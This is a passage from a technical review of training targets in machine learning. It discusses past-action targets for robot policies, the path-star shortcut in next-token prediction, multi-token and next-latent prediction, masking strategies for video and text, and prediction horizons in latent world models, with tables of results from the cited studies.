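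| Long square | 12% | 3% | 93% | 89% | 90% |

Torne and colleagues describe the improvement over other long-history diffusion policies as threefold, but in this table it is larger, from an average of 17% to 81%. It may be fairer to compare the result with short-history diffusion policies, which averaged 50%. On four tasks with real robots, past targets raised the success rate to 70%, compared with 15% for short-history policies.

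The regression policies hardly benefited, with averages of 65% and 68%. They solved both memory tasks without past targets, so remembering the past does not always require training with them. Giving the diffusion policies the past actions as extra inputs did not solve their problem either, and the policies did not learn to use this information.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They point out that the original diffusion policy already predicted past actions, and that this did not always make the policy work with long histories. They compared policies trained with and without past actions as targets, and found that these targets helped on two tasks with the usual amount of data. The difference was small with half as much data, and they concluded that the benefit of past targets alone was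 unclear.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of the gain to freezing the image encoder. To save memory, Torne and colleagues first trained the encoder with a short history, then froze it while training the rest of the policy with a long one. They believed this did not affect performance. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, freezing the encoder often improved the policy, and it seemed to work best together with past targets. One exception was a task in which the robot pushes a block to the centre and back.

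Torne and colleagues froze the encoder by default both with and without past targets, so freezing alone cannot explain the table. But the targets may have helped only because the encoder was frozen. The choice of network probably also matters. The transformer that Torne and colleagues used often failed in the re-examination, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. With a different network and enough demonstrations, long histories caused little or no loss of performance on most tasks. Each result in the re-examination comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

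### When past actions are useful targets

Suppose a robot picks up a block from the left or right of a table, moves it to the centre and then has to return it. Once the block is in the centre, the current image looks the same in both cases, so a policy without memory will choose the wrong side half the time. The earlier frames show which side the block came from, but a loss on future actions trains the policy to remember this only when the robot is about to return the block. A loss on past actions trains it to remember the side at every step while the pickup is still in the visible frames.

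Past targets do not change the best predictor, but they can keep a real policy from discarding information it needs later. MotionJEPA's second task kept moving objects in the latents in much the same way. Some researchers report a similar benefit from a loss on visible image patches.

Past targets are less likely to help when the policy already relies too much on its last action, or when the current observation contains everything it needs. The regression policies on the memory tasks had little to gain because they already remembered enough. If a driving policy stays stopped at a green light, a stronger memory of braking could make the problem worse unless the policy also learns when to brake. Comparing how predictable a policy's actions are with how predictable the expert's are can help engineers tell whether the policy relies too much or too little on past actions, though jerky movements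 from other causes also lower predictability.

Engineers who add past targets should leave them out of the score, because including them would inflate it, as the visible differences did for the oscillator. Torne and colleagues, for example, gave the policy 16 past frames and had it predict 32 actions, about half of which it had already taken.

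## Copying the revealed answer in next-token prediction

A language model rarely gains much by repeating its last word, but teacher forcing also lets it copy from the true earlier part of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to show what a network can fail to learn when it does this.

A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length. This one has three:

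- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63
- 17 → 5 → 91 → 30
- 17 → 76 → 24 → 11

The network receives all the edges in random order, the start node, and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. It has to write the path from the start node to the goal. If the start node is 17 and the goal is 30, the answer is 17, 5, 91, 30. The labels are random and change from graph to graph, so the network needs a general method. The simplest is to search backwards from the goal. The edge into 30 comes from 91, the edge into 91 comes from 5, and the edge into 5 comes from 17, so the first node after the start is 5.

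With teacher forcing, the network needs this search only to predict 5, because three edges leave 17 and the right one depends on the goal. When it has to predict 91, its input already includes 5, and only one edge leads away from 5. It can find 30 from 91 in the same way.

Following edges also removes most of the loss. With 100 possible labels, a network that gives every label equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 per node, or 13.8 for the three nodes after the start. A network that follows edges and guesses which arm to take has a total loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, 92% lower. This network gets 78% of the nodes right when given the true earlier nodes, but it writes the correct path only a third of the time when it must use its own predictions as input.

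### How the cheat leads to failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training goes wrong in the following steps.

1. The network learns the Clever Hans cheat early, because following an edge takes a single lookup.
2. Once it predicts the later nodes with near certainty, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Without the cheat, they could have taught the backward search. For example, a network that had to predict 91 without seeing 5 would need to look one step back from 30.
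3. Only the first node can still teach the search. But a search with one wrong step ends at an arbitrary node, so getting most of the steps right does not lower the loss. If each step could be any of ten operations, a three-step search has 1,000 possible combinations and a ten-step search has ten billion.
4. When the network generates a path, it picks an arm at random and follows it correctly to the wrong end.

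The third step relies on assumptions that may not hold for the path-star task. The backward search repeats one operation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network predisposed to repeat operations could learn the search quickly.

They trained a small transformer (GPT-Mini), a larger one already trained on text (GPT-2 Large), and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Each network was trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same size. The table shows the share of correct paths for GPT-2 Large. Path length includes the start node.

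| Arms | Path length | Normal training | Reversed path | No revealed answer | First node only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

After normal training, accuracy was close to one divided by the number of arms. The other two networks did about as badly. To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the first node of the true path with a random neighbour of the start. With up to ten arms, the networks followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time. GPT-Mini also completed paths of 40 nodes almost perfectly when given the correct first node, so the failure did not come from small errors building up along the path.

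Reversing the path makes every node easy to find, because only one edge leads into each node. The networks learned this version almost perfectly, except for the two smaller networks on graphs with 20 arms.

The researchers hid the answer during training by replacing the true earlier nodes with a repeated dummy token, so the network had to work out the whole path from the question. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the smaller graphs, and it learned the later nodes first, as it would if it searched backwards from the goal. But this training was often too difficult. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph and Mamba solved none.

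In the last column, the first node was the only target, and GPT-2 Large still failed. The later nodes therefore just stop helping the model learn the first choice and do not seem to make it harder. Giving more weight to rare decisions helped driving policies but is unlikely to help here, because training on the first node alone already gives it all the weight.

### Other reasons why the task is hard

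Later work found that the cheat is only part of the explanation. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) kept the edges of each arm together and in order, and put the question before the graph. With ordinary teacher forcing, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 training runs for each number of arms from two to five, but every run failed when the edges were in random order.

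Part of this improvement may come from another shortcut. With the edges in order, the first node is always a fixed distance before the goal in the input, so the network can find it by position. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, removed this shortcut by mixing the arms together while keeping each arm's edges in order, and the task was still learnable. A standard language model can pass information only forwards through its input, so it needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. Keeping the edges in order avoids this.

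Frydenlund also found changes that worked with edges in random order. One was to use any node on the correct arm as the target in training questions, instead of always using the last one. If the target is 5, the network can copy it as the first node. If it is 91, the network has to look back one step, and if it is 30, two. The network learns parts of the longer search from the easier questions. Training on arms of different lengths helped for the same reason. Both changes leave the cheat available, so preventing it is not necessary for learning the task.

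However, these solutions worked less well as the graphs grew. Naming any node on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed training set and 100 possible labels.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that choosing an arm is not the main difficulty. The network had to list the first and last node of every arm before writing the path. It learned to list the first nodes in the right order but usually could not match them with the correct last nodes. Matching them only requires following edges without writing down the nodes in between.

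*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network can learn the first node even when it is the only node of the path in the loss. The network memorised the edges of a single large graph during training, so the input contained only the goal. It was also trained to choose the first node for 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms it reached up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. It had learned similar internal vectors for nodes on the same arm, so it could find the first node by comparing vectors instead of searching step by step.

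Networks in the original setup do learn the cheat, and they then stop learning the search from the later nodes. But this does not make the first choice unlearnable. Whether a network learns it also depends on the order of the edges, the variety of the training questions and how the network stores the graph.

The result is also weak evidence about whether current language models can plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text generation. Their networks had to choose the first node before writing anything else. A language model that writes out its reasoning can start with the backward search, the version of the task that the networks learned easily. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary language models contain a lot of information about words beyond the next one, although this does not show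 that they plan well.

### Targets that reach further ahead

Researchers have tried to recover the lost training signal by changing what the network predicts. In the example, the different methods give the network these targets after it has read the start node, 17:

| Method | Target after 17 |
|---|---|
| Next token | 5 |
| Inserted future | 91, and then 5 |
| Two tokens at once | 5 and 91 |
| Set of future tokens | 5, and the set {30, 91} |
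| Next latent | 5, and the network's own latent after reading 5 |

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training text. They copied a later part of the path, placed it between two special markers before the first choice, and trained on a mixture of altered and original examples. In the example, the network can find 91 by looking back one step from 30, and then 5 by looking back one step more. With paths of five nodes, accuracy rose to 100% for 2, 5 and 20 arms, even when the network wrote the answer without an inserted part. With two arms and paths of ten nodes, the network still guessed when it wrote the answer without an inserted part, but its accuracy rose to 91% when it first generated one itself.

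The method also helped with a standard procedure for finding groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. Accuracy rose from 27% to 48% on the largest graphs tested, which had 15 nodes.

Multi-token prediction trains the network to output several future tokens at once. After reading tokens x₁ to xₜ, its loss is

−(1/k) · [log p₁(xₜ₊₁) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ)],

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities from k separate outputs. At generation time, the network can use the first output alone. In the example, the second output has to predict 91 before 5 is visible, so a single lookup from the last node is not enough.

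Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on 500,000 graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes, and found that predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They also tested trees that branch at every node, where models cannot cheat by copying the revealed answer. On these trees, next-token prediction did improve with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so its advantage does not come only from blocking the cheat.

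To explain this advantage, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes (the start, one middle node and the goal). The second output has to predict the goal, which is already in the question. This redundant target is useful because it trains the first layer to find the goal, so the second layer can then look up the node that leads to it.

The benefit depends on the task. Huang and colleagues also used 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy every clause of a formula. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 28.2% with two tokens and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, where the network combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven tokens.

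Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting one extra token was not enough to solve graphs with two arms and paths of six or eight nodes. Even predicting four extra tokens was not enough for the longer paths. They therefore added one output that predicts which tokens will appear later, but not their order, and the model solved both graphs perfectly.

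A set of future tokens can also include many irrelevant tokens. In another task, Mahajan and colleagues joined several unrelated groups of tokens into one sequence. Predicting the set no longer sped up learning when there were more than six groups. As an alternative, they train the main model to predict a learned summary of the text still to come. This summary is the latent of a second language model that reads the text from right to left.

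Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had the model predict its own next latent. If hₜ is the latent after token xₜ, a small network g learns to make

g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≈ hₜ₊₁.

This small network does not receive the list of edges, so it cannot look up the next node and must get the information it needs from hₜ. The latent target cannot collapse, because the model also has to predict the next token from it. With the original 200,000 training graphs, this method solved nearly all test graphs of three sizes, the largest with seven arms and paths of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction did not solve all three sizes, although its predictions extended as far as the goal.

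Teoh and colleagues also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Given the true earlier turns, all the networks predicted a legal next turn 100% of the time. The researchers then forced random detours at 75% of the steps. The next-token network completed a valid route in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for both next-latent and multi-token prediction. The networks therefore differed in how well they had learned the street layout, which next-turn accuracy did not show.

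### Results on ordinary text

Some large language models, including DeepSeek-V3, are already trained with multi-token prediction, but its benefits on ordinary text are uneven. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports that 7-billion-parameter models trained to predict two tokens did no better on multiple-choice questions than those trained to predict one, and models trained to predict four did slightly worse. When the multi-token models summarized a set of news articles, overlap with the reference summaries rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points, from about 17. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists further variants, including predicting the order of future tokens and predicting concepts that span several tokens.

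In the largest comparison here, Mahajan and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. ARC tests science, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and MBPP and HumanEval+ test programming. A mathematics or programming problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | Next token | One extra token | Set of future tokens | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
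| ARC-Easy | 71.8% | 73.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1% | 55.2% | 45.9% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K | 71.6% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| MATH | 34.2% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 35.1% |
| MBPP | 65.7% | 67.2% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8% | 54.1% | 50.0% | 54.1% |

Predicting the set of future tokens solved the path-star graphs perfectly, but on these six tests, with a window of 100 tokens, it beat next-token prediction only in programming. A window of 12 tokens did better, with gains on four tests. The learned summary was ahead on five, but its lead on MATH is within the statistical uncertainty. It also needs a second model of the same size, which roughly doubles the computation for training. Mahajan and colleagues did not test whether next-token prediction would have gained as much from the extra computation. In models with 3 billion parameters, the learned summary clearly beat next-token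 prediction on GSM8K and ARC-Easy but differed little or did worse on the other tests.

Next-latent prediction also gave only small gains on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight language tests was 58.8% with next-token prediction and 59.2% with the better of two next-latent versions, though that version was slightly worse at predicting the next token. The clearer benefit was that generation was up to 3.3 times faster, because the small network can draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check.

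## Hiding the copyable part: masks, shifts and longer horizons

A network cannot copy what it does not receive, so engineers can mask the part of the input it would copy, or move the target to a position the network has not yet seen. If the next position still looks too much like the present one, they can move the target several steps further ahead. These changes make copying less accurate, but they can also leave the network with too little information to predict anything useful.

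### Masking the same patches in every frame

A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing hidden parts of its input. On still images, engineers often hide a random 75% of the patches. In video, a patch that is hidden in one frame is often visible and almost unchanged in the next. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, argue that a network can then find the matching patch and copy it without learning what happens in the scene. Their remedy is tube masking:

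1. Take 16 frames from a video, skipping some in between so that neighbouring frames differ more.
2. Divide the clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames.
3. Choose 90% of the positions at random and hide them in every frame.
4. Give the encoder only the remaining 10%.
5. Train a smaller network to reconstruct the missing pixels from the encoder's output, and count the error only on those pixels.

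Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder to classify actions. The table compares masking methods on two datasets: Something-Something, where the classes depend on motion, and Kinetics-400, which has a more general set of actions.

| Hidden part | Something-Something | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Same 75% of positions in every frame | 68.0% | 79.8% |
| Same 90% of positions in every frame | 69.6% | 80.0% |
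| Random 90% of blocks | 68.3% | 79.5% |
| 14 of the 16 frames | 61.5% | 76.5% |

Hiding whole frames gave clearly the worst scores, which fits the idea that the network copies from the remaining frames. Tubes were only slightly better than random blocks, so hiding 90% of the video is probably enough to prevent most of the copying. Hiding that much also saves computation, because the encoder processes only a tenth of the clip. These scores come from classification after further training, so they do not show whether the network can forecast.

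Tube masking relies on objects staying roughly where they are. If a ball rolls out from behind the mask, the network can copy its appearance from a later frame. *MGMAE* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes the mask follow the motion. It draws a random mask for the middle frame and estimates the optical flow, which is how each pixel moves between frames. It uses the flow to shift the mask in earlier and later frames, so the same parts of an object stay hidden throughout the clip. Where the flow leads outside the picture, the mask keeps its original position.

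This gave higher accuracy than tube masking, especially on Something-Something. Estimating the flow requires an extra network or a slower traditional algorithm. A mask that follows a small object perfectly can also hide it for the whole clip, which leaves the network no way to predict it.

### Masking words that occur together

In text, a model can predict some hidden tokens from their neighbours alone. Masked language models such as BERT are usually trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the rest. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "eigenvalue", which BERT splits into "e", "igen", "val" and "ue". If only "igen" is hidden, the network can predict it from the other three pieces and ignore the rest of the sentence.

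To test whether this matters, they shrank the vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which raised the average word length from 1.08 tokens to 2.06. With random masking, the model's score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, fell from 79.3 to 72.8. When they always hid whole words, it fell only from 79.7 to 77.6. Some of the drop occurs because less text fits into the model's input when words take up more tokens, but this affects both versions equally.

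Common phrases cause the same problem. Levine and colleagues find them by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w₁w₂) = log [ p(w₁w₂) / (p(w₁)·p(w₂)) ].

In their training text, "book is" occurs about 41 times as often as "boolean algebra", but "boolean algebra" has a much higher PMI. For longer phrases, they calculate PMI for every way of splitting the phrase and keep the lowest value. Otherwise "Kuala Lumpur is" would score highly just because "Kuala Lumpur" does.

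PMI-Masking treats each of 800,000 phrases of two to five words, which cover about half of the training text, as a single unit for masking. The model matched the final performance of earlier masking methods in about half the training time. The method requires counting phrases in the whole training text beforehand.

### Revealing a few patches of the next frame

A mask can also hide more of one frame than another. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues gave their network all of one frame and a random 10% of the patches (about 100 of 1,024) of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. The network had to predict the full second frame. The visible patches are too few to show what the objects look like, so the network has to get their appearance from the first frame. But they do show where some parts of the scene have moved,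 and the network has to infer how everything else moved with them.

The revealed patches also reduce the blur that comes from averaging over possible futures. If a square could move left or right, a single revealed patch may show which way it went. But the network then does not have to predict the direction itself. It learns which things move together, but not necessarily when or why they start to move.

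Aw and colleagues trained one version on 868 hours of video recorded from young children's point of view. To find an object's outline, they moved one patch of the object and checked which other pixels the network moved with it. This method worked about as well as some networks trained on labelled outlines, and it could not have worked with a network that only copied the first frame.

The formula for the training loss covers the whole second frame, including the revealed patches. Those patches are exactly redundant, because the network can copy them from its input. With only 10% revealed, including them should make little difference to training, but it can matter a lot in a test.

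One of their tests shows a hand moving an object. The network receives the first frame, the patches where the hand ends up, and some border patches showing that the camera is still. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second frame than the first frame is, that is, if its skill score is above zero. A network that copies the first frame and pastes in the revealed patches predicts nothing about the object, but it puts the hand partly in the right place. If the revealed patches account for 30% of the squared difference between the two frames, this network has a skill of 0.3 on the whole picture and passes, even though its skill is zero on the patches that were never revealed. The error therefore has to be measured on those patches alone.

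### How much to hide

The choice of mask matters more when the network learns its own target. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, explain why. Let x be the visible patches, f(x) the encoder's output and t the latent of the hidden part. With squared error and the best possible predictor, the loss is the variance in t that remains once f(x) is known, and

E Var[t | f(x)] ≥ E Var[t | x].

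The loss reaches its minimum once the encoder's output predicts the target as well as the visible patches could. If blending neighbouring patches already predicts the target that well, training does not push the encoder to represent objects. In a JEPA whose target comes from a moving average of the same encoder, the targets then also become easy to predict by blending.

Xie and Alanwar tested this on photographs by changing the shape of the mask while hiding the same number of patches. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's output reached 40.8% accuracy with scattered masks, 64.3% with four large blocks and 40.3% with thin horizontal strips. The strips were as contiguous as the blocks, but every part of a strip was close to a visible patch.

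When Xie and Alanwar replaced the moving target with a frozen encoder, scattered masks reached 67.3% and block masks 68.8%, compared with 42.1% and 61.2% for a moving target on the same hardware. Mask shape therefore seems to matter mainly by changing the target that the encoder learns. However, the frozen encoder had been trained with block masks, so its latents may already have contained what a model learns from those masks. They did not test a frozen encoder with poorer latents.

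Hiding too much also lowers accuracy. On video with 90% of the patches hidden, scattered masks gave 40.6% accuracy and random tubes 37.5%, whereas Tong and colleagues found the opposite order for pixel targets. Another test used the large block masks of V-JEPA, a JEPA for video. Making 100 patches inside the blocks visible raised accuracy from 36.0% to 48.7%, probably because many hidden patches had been too far from any visible one to predict.

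*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar balance on photographs. Accuracy peaked at 67.8% when 29% of the patches were visible. It fell to 62.4% when smaller masks left 46% visible or larger ones left 16%.

Whole-frame masks were also the worst type in Xie and Alanwar's video tests, at both 50% and 90% masking. But hiding whole frames can work if they all come after the visible ones. In *Human-JEPA*, Wei, Sun and Zhao (2026) continued training an existing video JEPA on recordings of people, hiding the second half of each clip. The last hidden frames come about two seconds after the last visible one, and there are no later visible frames to copy from.

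This split raised the model's score for recognising the same person in different photographs from 0.437 to 0.464, while masks that covered the same blocks in every frame lowered it to 0.267. Both masks made action recognition worse, by 2.7 points with the split and 4.8 with the blocks. The split's benefit may depend on starting from a trained model, since masks that removed half of the time steps did poorly when Xie and Alanwar trained from scratch.

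### Shifting the target by one position

Language models normally avoid the need for a mask over the input because their target is the next token, which they have not yet received. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, applied this method to images. They cut each image into patches and turned each patch into a vector zₜ. A transformer reads these vectors in order and predicts the next one, ẑₜ₊₁, from z₁ to zₜ. The loss is the negative average similarity

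L = −average of cos(ẑₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁).

The target vectors are the network's input vectors, shifted one position later. Without the shift, the network would have to output zₜ after receiving zₜ, which it could do by copying its input. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, after 50,000 steps of this training followed by fine-tuning.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
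| Next vector, earlier patches visible | 76.8% |
| No shift | Fine-tuning failed |
| Next vector, all patches visible | 73.6% |
| Targets also adjusted to reduce the loss | Training collapsed |

The third version allows copying despite the shift, because every position can see the whole image, including the next patch. Its 73.6% accuracy after fine-tuning does not show that it learned much beforehand, since fine-tuning uses labels and can teach a network a lot by itself.

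When the target is already hidden, masking the input as well only removes useful information. Masking 60% of the input vectors reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 75.7% in a longer run. The shift also limits each prediction to earlier patches, although an image has no natural order. In an improved version of the model, letting patches attend to each other in both directions during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81.3% to 82.5%.

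Moving the target by one position removes exact copies but not near-copies, because adjacent patches of sky are very similar, and so are adjacent moments of speech.

### Predicting several steps ahead

Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, expected this local smoothness to be enough for predicting the next frame of speech. A frame here is a list of 80 numbers that describe which frequencies are present in a short stretch of sound. They therefore trained networks to predict the frame n steps ahead, with the loss

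L = Σ |xᵢ₊ₙ − yᵢ|,

where yᵢ is the network's output after frame xᵢ. To see what the networks had learned, they used a linear classifier to identify speech sounds from the last layer. They also tested whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The last row of the table uses the first layer of the three-layer network, which was the best layer for recognising speakers.

| Error | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
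|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds, one layer | 39.4% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
| Speech sounds, three layers | 37.2% | 36.7% | 33.5% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Speech sounds, four layers | 36.2% | 34.4% | 34.5% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Speaker, first layer | 3.43% | 3.86% | 3.79% | 3.86% | 4.07% | 4.86% |

The same classifier had an error of 50.0% on the original frames, so even next-frame prediction taught the networks something useful. For recognising speech sounds, a target two or three steps ahead was usually better, but the error was higher again at 20 steps. The speaker was easiest to recognise after training on the next frame, so the best horizon depends on what the network is meant to learn.

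Predictions of more distant targets lose detail because the present contains less information about them. If a feature has a correlation of ρ from one step to the next, and its earlier history doesn't improve the prediction, the best linear prediction n steps ahead has an R² of ρ²ⁿ. For a fast feature with ρ = 0.9, R² falls from 0.81 at one step to 0.015 at 20, while for a slow feature with ρ = 0.99 it falls only from 0.98 to 0.67. At 20 steps, the network gains almost nothing by representing the fast feature, and training with squared error leads it to predict little more than that feature's average.

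A distant target does not prevent copying of slow features either. Using the slow feature's current value to predict its value 20 steps ahead still gives an R² of 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67. One possible compromise is to predict a near and a distant target together, because the near target rewards keeping fast detail and the distant one rewards learning about motion. For robots, predicting four future latents worked slightly better than predicting only the next one. Results are mixed for language models that predict several tokens.

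### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested several horizons in a simulation called PokeWorld. A robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object always looks the same, but its mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from one episode to the next. Its velocity v follows

m·dv/dt = f − γ·m·v + w,

where w is the force from the walls and f is the force from the finger. Apart from some damping, f equals k·d^(3/2), where d is how far the finger presses into the object. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, and mass determines how much a push changes its velocity. Stiffness mostly affects the peak force on the finger and hardly changes the motion.

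The researchers trained JEPAs on 4,000 episodes of 64 steps. In each model, a transformer combines the past frames and actions into a vector, and separate output heads use it to predict latents. Heads that predict more distant latents also receive the actions in between. After training, the researchers froze each model and used linear readouts to recover the object's position and velocity. The table gives the R² of these readouts.

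| Prediction heads | Position, grey frames | Velocity, grey frames | Velocity, frames with differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the next step | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One for the next step, given the next action | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Three for the next step, given the next action | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| One each for 1, 4 and 16 steps | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The three next-step heads had the same total weight in the loss as the heads at 1, 4 and 16 steps, so the improvement in the last row came mainly from the longer horizons, not from more heads or more weight in the loss. The input in the last column included the difference between consecutive frames, which shows the motion directly. The velocity readout with one next-step head was still only 0.40, so missing input information cannot explain the poor result.

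A short calculation shows why the horizon matters. An object with velocity v and drag γ glides a distance of

v·(1 − e^(−γτ))/γ

in time τ. One step in PokeWorld lasts 0.05 seconds. With a drag of 2, the object moves 0.048v in one step and 0.40v in sixteen. Predicting its position without using its velocity therefore produces about 70 times as much squared error at sixteen steps as at one. In latents the ratio will differ, but the reason is the same as for the oscillator, where the velocity explained only 1% of the variance one step ahead.

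Tan and colleagues also varied which sensors the model received and which it had to predict. The finger's touch sensor records the contact force, including its peak. This table gives the readout of stiffness.

| Input | Target | Stiffness readout |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Latents | −0.03 |
| Images, finger position, touch | Latents | −0.01 |
| Images | Latents and touch | 0.43 |
| Images, finger position, touch | Latents, finger position, touch | 0.50 |

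Giving the model touch as an input did not help, because stiffness has so little effect on future latents that the model could ignore it without increasing its loss. Training the model to predict touch made stiffness useful, but stiffness was no longer recoverable when moments of contact were left out of the touch loss. The best readout was still below the 0.78 that a separate network reached when trained to estimate stiffness from the same sensors.

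The readout of drag can be a misleading guide to how well a model predicts drag's effects. While the finger was pushing the object, the readout was never above 0.14, since the push had a much larger effect on the motion. It was better when the object glided freely, though still well below what the sensors allowed. Yet the model's predicted glides shortened with increasing drag at almost exactly the right rate. Another model had extra targets designed to make the physical parameters easy to read. Its readout of drag on glides was almost perfect, but it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

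The extra targets also raised the readout of mass from 0.10 to 0.48 without making the predicted effect of a push more accurate. The researchers then froze that model and trained new heads on it. A head trained to predict future latents had a relative error of 0.34 in the effect of a push, while a head trained directly on the effect had an error of 0.19. The frozen model therefore contained much of the necessary information, but the head trained to predict latents had not learned to use it.

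On recordings of real robots, Tan and colleagues tried to recover the force on the robot's wrist 0.4 seconds ahead. Copying the present force gave an R² of 0.31. A model that received the force as input and was trained to predict it reached 0.47, a skill of 0.23. A model that received the force but was trained to predict only latents scored −0.10, worse than an untrained network, which scored 0.38. Although the force target overlaps with the input, it kept the model from discarding the force. Past actions had a similar effect as targets for some robot policies. Predicting force from images alone did not work here, presumably because the images contained too little information about it.

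These models were small, with about five million parameters, and the simulated world had only two dimensions. Larger models might keep more physical information without such targets.

### Adding a loss on visible patches

The masking methods above count errors only on the hidden part. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) added a loss on visible patches. In the team's earlier model, V-JEPA 2, each patch's latent contained little usable detail about that patch. The researchers suspected that the encoder was using these latents to store information about the whole scene, since the loss did not require them to describe their own patches.

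The new loss compares the predictor's output pᵢ for each visible patch with a target latent tᵢ, which comes from a moving average of the encoder that sees the whole video:

L = L_hidden + average over visible patches of λᵢ·‖pᵢ − tᵢ‖₁, with λᵢ = λ/√dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the distance from the patch to the nearest hidden one. A visible patch four positions away counts half as much as one next to the hidden region.

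This target is redundant by design, so if a patch's latent mainly describes that patch, the predictor can return it unchanged and be nearly right. Mur-Labadia and colleagues warn that the model may copy in this way. The possibility of copying may also explain why the loss helps with local detail. The loss favors latents that describe their own patches, which helps with tasks that need local detail, such as outlining objects, but leaves less room for information about the rest of the scene.

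The table gives results for outlining objects (ADE20K), recognising actions (Something-Something) and classifying photographs (ImageNet). The first three versions with the new loss use λ = 0.5.

| Loss | ADE20K | Something-Something | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches only | 22.2 | 72.8% | 82.2% |
| Visible patches too, constant weight | 27.5 | 53.8% | not reported |
| Constant weight, introduced gradually | 32.2 | 61.5% | not reported |
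| Weighted by distance, introduced gradually | 33.8 | 62.5% | 72.6% |
| The same, with several encoder layers | 38.6 | 72.1% | 80.8% |

The new loss improved the outlines but made recognition much worse. Introducing it gradually helped, perhaps because the network first had to learn to predict hidden patches. Most of the lost recognition returned in the last version, in which the predictor receives the outputs of several encoder layers and also predicts several layers.

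The complete V-JEPA 2.1 recipe had mixed effects on forecasting. From V-JEPA 2 to V-JEPA 2.1, both at one billion parameters, the score for predicting a cook's next action fell from 39.7 to 38.4, while the score for predicting when and where a person would next touch an object rose from 6.02 to 6.75. The two recipes also use different training data, so these results do not isolate the effect of the loss on visible patches.

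Lowe and colleagues tried the same loss in their image model, and by itself it lowered every score they measured. The table shows three of those scores.

| Version | ImageNet, linear classifier | ImageNet, attention-based classifier | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8% | 74.4% | 26.6 |
| With loss on visible patches | 58.0% | 70.4% | 20.8 |
| With several encoder layers given to the predictor | 69.6% | 74.6% | 26.1 |
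| With both | 68.6% | 74.0% | 25.6 |

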